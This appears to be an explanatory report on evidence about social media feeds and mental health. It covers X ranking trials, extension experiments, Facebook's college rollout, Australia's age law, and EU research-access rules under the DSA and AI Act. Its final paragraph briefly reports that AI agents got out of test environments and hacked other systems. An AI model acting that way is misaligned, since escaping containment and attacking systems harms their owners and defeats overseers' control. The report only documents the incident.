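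People who switched to this feed began following some of the accounts it promoted. They were 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also became more likely to follow political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the whole increase.

Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in their chronological feed as well. At the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 points higher in the chronological tabs of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than in the tabs of people who had never switched. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on the small group who ran the extension.

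Even a few new accounts can change a chronological feed considerably. Suppose someone follows 200 accounts that each post once a day, then adds five activists who each post 20 times a day. The activists now supply 100 of the 300 daily posts, a third of the feed.

An experiment that only turns ranking off can miss this effect. Two people who have used the ranked feed for years may both follow the same five activists because of it. If one of them switches to the chronological feed, both still see the activists' posts, so a survey may find little difference between them even though ranking has influenced both. The trial's control group cannot show what people would have thought if they had never used the ranked feed.

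The table fits this explanation. After seven weeks, the people who switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. This is only suggestive, because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the trial and may have differed in other ways.

The people who started on the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they used X more often. These differences could explain why turning ranking on had an effect and turning it off did not. Adjusting for such traits did not change the result, but people who avoid X's default feed may react differently to it for reasons nobody measured. PsyPost (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Philine Widmer, as saying that they "did not expect the effects to be so clearly one-directional".

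The trial also did not move anyone onto the ranked feed and then back again, so it did not test Scimex's statement that the shift persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. A stronger test would give chronological users the ranked feed for several weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again later.

### Why Facebook's results might differ

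The results from X and Facebook conflict less than they appear to. On both platforms, turning ranking off produced no significant change in political attitudes. On X, turning it on had an effect, but the 2020 Facebook study did not test this.

Ranking may still matter less on Facebook. X's ranked feed shows people posts from accounts they do not follow, whereas Facebook's feed in 2020 mostly showed posts from friends, groups and Pages that users had already chosen, so it would have had fewer chances to change whom they followed.

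The direction in which the ranking shifts political content may also matter. X's feed increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats and for everyone else. A feed that showed each side more of its own views might push people in opposite directions and leave the average opinion unchanged.

The two experiments also differed in what they measured and when they ran. The main attitude measures on Facebook concerned polarization, which a general shift to the right would not necessarily increase, since a Democrat who becomes slightly more conservative moves closer to the other party. The X trial took place more than a year before a presidential election, whereas the Facebook experiment ran during one, when Meta had emergency measures in place.

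Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their explanation could also account for political effects in deactivation experiments, because people who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. The conservative shift on X is consistent with the estimate that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Trump in 2020, but that estimate did not meet the study's own significance threshold, so it adds little support.

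### Reordering feeds with a browser extension

A trial that relies on X's settings can test only the feeds X offers, but a browser extension lets researchers test feeds they design themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to change how much hostile political content people saw on X. They reported the experiment in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, and *Science* published the paper in 2025.

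The extension sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. It flagged any post with at least four of them. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

The trial took place in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved flagged posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts that matched the user's politics, which increased exposure by 23%. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because they could not search all of X's posts.

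People who saw less hostile content felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 points colder (interval −4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects were in opposite directions in two separate experiments. About three-quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X, so probably few guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

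The researchers compare these effects to about three years of change in American polarization. However, they surveyed people the day after the trial, so the effects might have faded within a week. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had already disappeared by the time of that survey. The sample was also unusual because it included only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

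This result is compatible with the null result on polarization in the trial of X's own feeds. Switching between those feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of news and entertainment, whereas the extension targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. Piccardi and colleagues show that such posts can affect people's feelings, but not whether X's ranking makes its users more hostile than a chronological feed would.

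Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a much larger scale in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five new ranking systems, which ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. One system promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and moved insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

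Across all five systems, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. This is equivalent to about 1.3 years of the national trend by the benchmark used for the Facebook trials (0.027 ÷ 0.021). Stray and colleagues estimated two and a half years, using only the 1.5-point fall in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Part of that fall came from people liking their own party less.

The evidence for this effect is modest. The researchers tested ten main outcomes and report p < 0.05 for polarization, so the result would probably not remain significant after the simplest correction for multiple tests. They received 16,823 responses to the first survey but only 3,739 to the last, although they found no sign that dropout differed between groups. Most of the 2020 Facebook experiments had confidence intervals that easily include an effect this small, so it does not contradict their null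 results.

The new feeds also led people to spend slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and to report somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. The trial found no effect on well-being. But *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a smaller trial that used the same technical system, found that hiding toxic posts made people feel worse.

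That trial followed 664 people for six weeks. Hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts does not by itself explain the result. People who stopped seeing toxic posts also felt lonelier, perhaps because some of those posts came from people they knew. The result is surprising and the sample is small, so another team should repeat the trial before anyone bases policy on it.

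### What outsiders gain and lose

The main advantage of working without the company is that researchers can choose what to test. According to the observer of the 2020 partnership, Meta would not let the academics invent new interventions, whereas extension studies have tested several. Extension studies can also change competing platforms at the same time, which no single company could do. Other teams can reuse the method too. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*) that the extension's code is free for anyone to use.

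A browser extension can replace some of the company's records. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that their participants saw. Meta did not give the 2020 academics this much detail about individual users. But the extension's records cover only desktop browsers, and most social media use happens on phones. Someone might see a calmer feed at work and the ordinary one on the train home, so the measured effect would be smaller than if every feed had changed. The trial of X's own settings had less of this problem because people can also change tabs in the phone app.

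Small samples are another serious limitation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 SD, a simple trial needs a standard error of no more than 0.027 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.0096 SD. With two equal groups, that takes:

4 ÷ 0.0096² ≈ 43,000 people

Adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce this number considerably, but recruiting enough people would still be difficult for most university teams. Facebook had 231 million adult users in the United States in 2020, so Meta would need only about 0.02% of them to reach 43,000 people.

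Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company changed its ranking during the study. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own trial, and the emergency measures of 2020 show that partnership with a company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Results may also go out of date quickly. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith reports a warning from the researchers Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not be relevant to X now.

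### How companies can stop outside research

A company can make this research harder by changing its product. X's "Following" tab no longer shows the newest posts first by default. According to Social Media Today, X now uses its AI model Grok to sort the tab by predicted engagement and relevance. In an announcement quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*, Musk says users can still choose a chronological version. Researchers could therefore repeat the 2023 trial with different instructions, but only while X keeps that option.

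Companies can also close the tools that researchers use to collect data, or start charging for them. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. These changes make it harder to study what is spreading across a platform, but they matter less to an extension trial, which collects its own data from volunteers.

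Terms of service are a more direct threat, because they often forbid scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages. A volunteer can agree to share data with researchers but can't waive the company's rules. Companies can also rewrite those rules. *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta changed the wording of its terms after the earlier version exposed potential legal loopholes.

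In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind New York University's Ad Observatory. Their volunteers had installed an extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the tool collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to enforce its rules. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose messages were already public. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

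The privacy concern is stronger for experiments that change whole feeds. An extension that does this may send researchers posts written by a volunteer's friends, who have not consented. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app harvested data about millions of Facebook users through their friends. But researchers can reduce this risk and still do the research. In the 2023 trial, the extension saved posts to a file on the participant's own computer, and participants chose whether to upload it. Gauthier and colleagues also left account names and the text of posts out of the data they published. Companies could reasonably demand precautions like these instead of banning the tools.

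In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over scraping. The non-profit had collected posts for reports criticising X's handling of hate speech and disinformation. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that supported CCDH in the case, X argued that CCDH had accessed data unlawfully and cost it advertising revenue. A federal judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the suit in March 2024. Courthouse News reports that he considered CCDH's work news gathering and found it protected by a California law against lawsuits meant to suppress speech.

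X appealed, and EFF (2024) argued in a brief to the appeals court that California law bars companies from enforcing contract terms that discourage speech on matters of public interest. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical of X's case at a hearing. X had also lost a separate scraping suit in May 2024, partly because of copyright law, according to Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024).

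Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage research, because defending against it takes money and years of work. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that X has sued in several countries, says it has spent millions of dollars on the litigation. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (December 2025) reported that an appeals court had overturned an order blocking X's cases in Ireland and Singapore. A university team that pays its participants a few dollars each could hardly afford such a dispute.

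## Facebook's arrival at US colleges: effects over years and whole communities

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X could not measure effects that build up over years or across whole communities. Facebook's early growth offers a way to look for both. Between February 2004 and September 2006, the site opened to one set of US colleges after another, and most students joined soon after it reached their college. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staged arrival to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

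### Comparing colleges with and without Facebook

To join Facebook, a student needed an email address from a college it had admitted. Braghieri and colleagues collected admission dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the most recently admitted colleges. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health from 2000 to 2008. They used the answers to build an index of poor mental health, covering symptoms such as hopelessness and anxiety as well as treatment for depression.

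Students' mental health may have changed after 2004 for many reasons, so a comparison of the same college before and after Facebook's arrival would prove little. Comparing colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not would also mislead, because Facebook admitted selective colleges first. The researchers combined the two comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the index rises by 0.12 SD at a college that gets Facebook, and by 0.04 SD over the same period at one still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

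0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 SD

The estimate was 0.085 SD, with a standard error of 0.033, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers calculate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. They also calculate that Facebook could account for 24% of the growth in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. That figure is much less certain because it depends on further assumptions, including that Facebook's effect did not change over those years and does not accumulate. The study's own results cast doubt on the second of these.

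The researchers found that students' mental health worsened with each additional semester of access to Facebook, up to five. They compared students who had had access for different lengths of time. In early 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had had access for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. Five semesters of access raised the chance of a depression diagnosis by about 32% and of being in therapy for depression by about 50%. These are relative increases from low starting rates, and many people have now used social media for much longer than two and a half years.

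The harm was greater among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their classmates because they lived off campus or had credit card debt. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. Both findings suggest that students mistook a flattering selection of posts for ordinary student life.

### Were the colleges comparable?

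Difference-in-differences requires that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at colleges that got it early and those that got it late (parallel trends). Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts this because the study relies heavily on comparing universities such as Harvard and Duke with community colleges. Before Facebook existed, students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect the study reports.

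If two colleges start with different rates of depression, the method can find a false effect even when the same events affect both. Suppose 20% of students at an early college and 10% at a late one are depressed, and a recession raises both rates by a tenth, to 22% and 11%. Depression has risen by two points at the early college and one point at the late one, so the method would attribute a one-point rise to Facebook.

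When the researchers left out the earliest group of colleges, the estimate fell from 0.085 to 0.059 SD and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they left out the latest group. The drop to 0.059 is small enough to be chance. Braghieri and colleagues also replied to Eckles that the earliest group should show a larger effect, since its students were at higher risk and had Facebook the longest. Eckles answered that a higher starting risk is itself a reason to doubt parallel trends.

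Several checks support the study's finding. The gap between early and late colleges showed no clear drift in the years before Facebook arrived, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Allowing each group of colleges its own steady trend reduced the effect only slightly, to 0.077 SD. The researchers also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had Facebook for different lengths of time. This comparison does not assume parallel trends between colleges, and it also suggested harm. The evidence is stronger than a simple correlation between social media use and depression, but weaker than if Facebook had admitted colleges in random order.

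### What individual trials miss

The health survey did not ask who used Facebook. The 0.085 SD is therefore an average over everyone at a college, including the roughly 15% of students without an account, whose lives may have changed because their friends had joined. A trial that pays individuals to leave cannot capture that part of the effect, as a simple formula shows:

outcome = *a* × own use + *b* × share of others using

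The outcome is symptoms of poor mental health, measured in standard deviations, and own use is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user. The values *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15 are invented.

| Situation | Calculation | Symptoms due to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it | 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 | 0.20 SD |
| One person leaves | 0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 | 0.15 SD for that person |
| Everyone leaves | 0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 | 0 |

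Removing one person shows only *a*, an improvement of 0.05 SD, while removing everyone shows *a* + *b*, an improvement of 0.20 SD. A larger trial would estimate *a* more precisely but would still not measure *b*. The 19,857 people in the 2020 Facebook deactivation trial made up less than 0.01% of the platform's adult users in the United States, so those who left and those who stayed both had almost as many users around them as before.

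When Facebook reached a college and 85% of students joined, both parts of the formula changed. With the invented values, average symptoms would rise by 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 SD. The college study can therefore detect community-wide effects but cannot separate them from the effects of a student's own use.

The real data give no sign that *b* is three times as large as *a*. Facebook's arrival increased severe depression by 0.07 SD, while the 2018 deactivation trial found an effect of 0.09 SD on a similar question. Braghieri and colleagues note that this similarity is consistent with the effect coming mainly from people's own use, though they warn that the two studies differ in period, participants and method. In principle, *b* could even have the opposite sign to *a*. For example, if users passed on helpful news to friends who were not on Facebook, a trial of individuals would overstate the total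 harm.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both parts of the formula in dollars. In 2023 they asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. As in the 2018 deactivation trial, a random offer gave students a reason to answer truthfully.

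| Who would leave for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| The student, after researchers had asked all other participants at the college to leave | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| All participants at the college, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These averages come from the revised paper and differ slightly from the $59 and $28 that Donaldson reports for TikTok. About 60% of the TikTok users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Only 46% of the Instagram users were, although the Instagram average also shows a willingness to pay.

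If the outcome in the formula is now benefit in dollars, TikTok's *a* is 55 and *a* + *b* is −24:

*b* = −24 − 55 = −$79

On average, then, these students would rather use TikTok than be without it while others have it, but they consider being without it $79 worse when others have it than when nobody does. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". When they asked why people kept using a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The formula simplifies by treating *a* as fixed, but the table shows that an account is worth less once others leave.

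The experiment measured students' preferences rather than their health. A student might want TikTok gone because it makes people depressed, because it wastes time, or because they dislike seeing friends stare at their phones. To test whether students simply disliked technology, the researchers asked a separate group about map apps. Those students also valued the apps less when everyone would lose them, but on average they still wanted payment. This makes a general dislike of technology an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that TikTok damages anyone's mental health. The $55 that students wanted for quitting on their own is also not evidence that TikTok is good for them.

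The choice about everyone was also rather hypothetical. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a college, and the panel they recruited from contained about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the study. Participants nevertheless estimated, on average, about a 45% chance that it would be carried out for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were more eager for everyone to leave. Selection may be a bigger problem, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

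### Australia's restriction on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. This is closer to making everyone leave at once, at least among children, though they can still view whatever a platform shows without a login.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first results, comparing the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The most common reason children gave for still having an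 account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* cites a count of 4.7 million accounts removed by platforms, belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children. The count and the survey can both be right if many children kept another account, opened a new one or watched without logging in.

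Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. This says almost nothing about whether social media harms them, because so few stopped using it. Even with the invented values of *a* and *b*, a fall of 4.4 percentage points in use would improve average mental health by only:

0.044 × 0.20 ≈ 0.009 SD

A survey of 803 children could not detect a change that small. Children's beliefs changed more than their behaviour. The share who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If fear of missing out keeps people on these platforms, this shift could eventually matter more than the first wave of account removals. Holt (2026) notes in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children also reported using messaging apps and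 video games more often, while their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

The regulator's survey has no comparison group. Between the two rounds, the children grew older, a new school year began, and the law received a lot of publicity. Any of these could have changed their answers.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with regression discontinuity, comparing adolescents just under 16 with others just over it. The two groups should be alike except that the law covers only the younger one. The study followed 408 adolescents for about three months and found no detectable effect on social media use. But its analysis of daily use relied on only 87 people near the cut-off, and the interval ran from −92 to 83 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out either a large decrease or a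 large increase.

More participants would narrow the interval, but this design has two other weaknesses. Someone who turned 16 a month before the follow-up survey had spent most of the law's first three months under the restriction, so the two groups' experiences differed less than you would expect from their ages. The design also doesn't capture *b*, for the same reason deactivation trials don't. People just under and just over 16 share classrooms and friends, so if the law changed social life for everyone at a school, the change would affect both groups and cancel out in the comparison.

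Australia introduced the law everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare communities that have it with Australian communities still waiting for it, as they could with colleges and Facebook in 2004. They could instead compare Australian children with children in countries that have no such law. Governments planning similar restrictions could make evaluation easier by starting them in different regions at different times. Barnes and colleagues plan a second survey for December 2026, and eSafety plans further rounds until late 2027, with larger samples and phone-tracking data. Researchers will learn more about children's health from those results if platforms have enforced the age limit by then.

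### When the platform has changed before the results arrive

The college study covers longer exposure and whole communities, but only for an early version of Facebook. In 2004 and 2005 the site had profiles and lists of friends but no feed for an algorithm to rank, so the results are about joining a social network, not about a feed algorithm. Braghieri and colleagues argue that the results still matter because people continue to compare themselves with others on social media, and that ranked feeds, video and smartphones may have made this worse. Their argument is plausible, but the study cannot test it.

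Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that this problem of temporal validity affects even the most careful experiments on social media. Scientists normally learn how far a finding applies by repeating the study elsewhere or later. But Instagram's feed became far more algorithmic in 2021 in response to TikTok, so the 2020 experiment with a chronological feed was "already historical" when it was published in 2023. Meta is also unlikely to allow another partnership on that scale. Munger concludes that a one-off experiment produces findings that quickly become outdated, and that its rigour is of little use if nobody can say how the result applies to the present.

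The paper on the 2020 deactivation trial warned against generalising beyond its sample and period. It maintained that the trial could still inform expectations about social media in the last weeks of a major election, and "constrain the discussion" of social media's effects on democracy. Munger objects to the second claim and asks what people could say before the trial that they cannot say now.

The trial's interval of about ±1.6 percentage points rules out a five-point change in turnout among participants who spent five weeks off Facebook before the 2020 presidential election. Before the trial, an effect that large was a reasonable claim. The trial does not rule out effects that take years to build up, such as those of accounts that a ranked feed has led people to follow.

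An old result can also narrow the range of plausible effects today, provided that researchers allow for change. In 2020, leaving Facebook changed affective polarization by −0.031 SD, with a standard error of about 0.016. Suppose that changes to the platform since then have typically moved the true effect by 0.05 SD in either direction. The uncertainty about today's effect is then:

√(0.016² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.052 SD

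This gives a 95% range of about −0.13 to 0.07 SD, so the old trial no longer shows whether leaving Facebook would raise or lower polarization. An effect of 0.3 SD over five weeks would still be very surprising.

The weak point in this calculation is the 0.05, which is invented. Munger's criticism applies here because the published experiments do not estimate how fast their results go out of date. Researchers could estimate this by repeating the same trial every few years. Deactivation trials already provide a short series. They found small improvements in well-being in 2018, 2020 and 2022, which suggests that this result, at least, has lasted several years.

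## Access that the law requires

The academics who changed Facebook's feed in 2020 needed Meta's permission, and the teams that changed feeds on X without permission did not have the company's records. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a regulator order a company to give researchers data. The procedure for requesting internal data opened in October 2025, but no regulator had approved a request by mid-September 2026.

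### Public and internal data

The DSA's strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designates these services, which include some run by Meta, X, Google and TikTok, according to the legal summary *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and people's mental well-being. Researchers can use the Act only to study these risks in the EU or to judge what a company is doing about them. The Act does not list affective polarization as one of these risks, so a team studying it would probably have to present it as a risk to civic discourse.

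Article 40 of the Act, which appears in full in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers public and internal data. Public data is what anyone can see in the service's interface, such as public posts. Researchers ask the company for it directly, and they can work for a non-profit organisation rather than a university. To get internal data, which outsiders cannot see, researchers must belong to a research organisation and convince a regulator that they need it.

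The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for access to internal data and gives examples of what researchers can request. These include records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different users.

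### How a request for internal data works

Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on requests. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but its opinion does not bind the one that decides. Researchers outside the EU can also apply. Most decisions fall to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

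The regulator checks seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project. They must show that they can keep the requested data secure, that they need all of it, and that they will use it only to study systemic risks. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets a deadline and specifies how the researchers will access the data. The company might transfer the data to them, or let them analyse it on a secure system that prevents them from copying it out.

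The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing the data over may seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. In either case it has to suggest an alternative. If the regulator rejects its objection, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part.

| Step | Time limit |
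|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator rules on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

The working days add up to 145, or 29 weeks, and the other 30 days bring the total to about 33 weeks. So the procedure could take more than seven months, even if the regulator met all its deadlines. The steps that follow a company's objection take about 17 of those weeks. By the end, a feed or chatbot may have changed several times. Old records can still show what the earlier version did, but the procedure is too slow for studying a problem while it is happening.

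### No power to order an experiment

Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but neither they nor a regulator acting for them can use it to make a company change anyone's feed. A team that wanted to repeat the 2020 feed experiments in Europe would still need Meta's agreement.

The nearest substitute is the results of experiments the company has already run. A/B tests assign users at random, but the company chose what to test and measure, and may have recorded clicks and time spent but not whether users felt lonelier. Access to a complete set of tests would at least address one problem with industry research, which is that a company can publish its favourable results and withhold the rest.

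Researchers first have to know that the tests exist. The delegated act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference in September 2026 that the catalogues were still superficial, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Participants in the DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report* suggested making an exploratory request first and using the results to write a better one. That is sensible, but if each request needs its own vetting, two rounds could take 32 weeks, not counting any delay if the company objects.

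Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", so its meaning is also disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies take advantage of this by reading the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymised, aggregated numbers. Under that reading, researchers could not get internal policies or records of design decisions, which the workshop's participants thought should count as data.

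Companies must give approved researchers whatever they need to understand the data, including logs of changes to the system. This less noticed provision may turn out to be one of the most useful. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 asked for more detail about its emergency measures and did not get it. With dated logs, researchers can check whether the system stayed the same during a study, and sometimes compare users' behaviour before and after a change, although this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

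### The first year of requests

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications, for a study of paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of the seven conditions.

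Some of the reasons were substantive. The regulator wanted the team to better justify the data and time period it had requested, and to give more detail on security. But the team also failed to prove that its members worked at universities. They did, but the documents it sent were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but later learned that Irish law governed the whole procedure.

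Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, and they now advise researchers to treat it as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Large universities can probably manage that, but a small research group with an equally good question may not be able to.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) reported that a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access. Weller told the September conference that regulators had still approved no applications. In its first ten months, the law produced no study based on internal data. Regulators go through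 several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval, so some of the delay reflects caution with a new procedure, and the approval rate may improve.

Access to public data began earlier and has worked better, though not well. Bekavac and Mayer cite researchers' complaints that companies vet applications by unclear standards, reject some without explanation and take weeks or months to reply.

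The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. It imposed the first such fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data, and the others concerned X's paid blue check marks and its archive of advertisements. The Commission has also accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. These cases show that it will enforce the rules on public data. It has not yet had occasion to enforce the rules on internal data, because no company has received a reasoned request that it could refuse.

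### What researchers could request about ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, puts OpenAI's deadline for complying with the extra rules at the end of November, but the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months, until January 2027. Even a team that applied in the first week of January might therefore not get a decision until late April or later. OpenAI's EU company is Irish, so Coimisiún na Meán would presumably make the decision.

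The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT for ordinary conversation, which does not necessarily involve a web search. It is unclear whether the Act's strictest rules cover those conversations. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages, which suggests a narrow reading. But OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may qualify as one.

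The data researchers can get depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. They have a strong case for requesting data on search, such as which news sites ChatGPT cites, how often people open the links, and what OpenAI's own tests of the feature found. They would have a harder time getting data on how often conversations turn to self-harm, or whether heavy users become more isolated, because most of those conversations probably have nothing to do with search. The Act counts harm to mental well-being as a systemic risk, but only when it comes from something the designation covers.

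The right to public data may not help much here, because ChatGPT writes most of its answers for one person in a private conversation. Its interface therefore has much less public material to collect than a social network, where thousands of people can see the same post.

Researchers can already ask about AI search elsewhere, because Google Search is a designated service. In the first week of the new procedure, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. It wants to know whether the summaries deprive news sites of readers. The request is well chosen because Google can count nearly everyone, while volunteers with browser extensions could supply only a small sample.

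### The AI Act: tests by the Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 allows an evaluation either to check whether a developer is obeying the law, if the documents it has supplied are not enough to tell, or to investigate risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

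The Commission's AI Office runs these evaluations and may appoint independent experts to carry them out. Some may come from the Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can also prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a risk.

This access is much deeper than what the DSA offers, but far fewer people can use it. A university team cannot apply to evaluate a model for its own research, and an expert appointed by the Commission works on the Commission's question. Article 92 contains no right to publish the results, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect source code and trade secrets. An evaluation could therefore lead to a fine or a safer model without other researchers seeing the evidence.

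The Act also has exemptions for research, and lawyers disagree about how much they cover. It does not apply to models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The disagreement began to matter in practice after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers argue the exemptions cover such testing.

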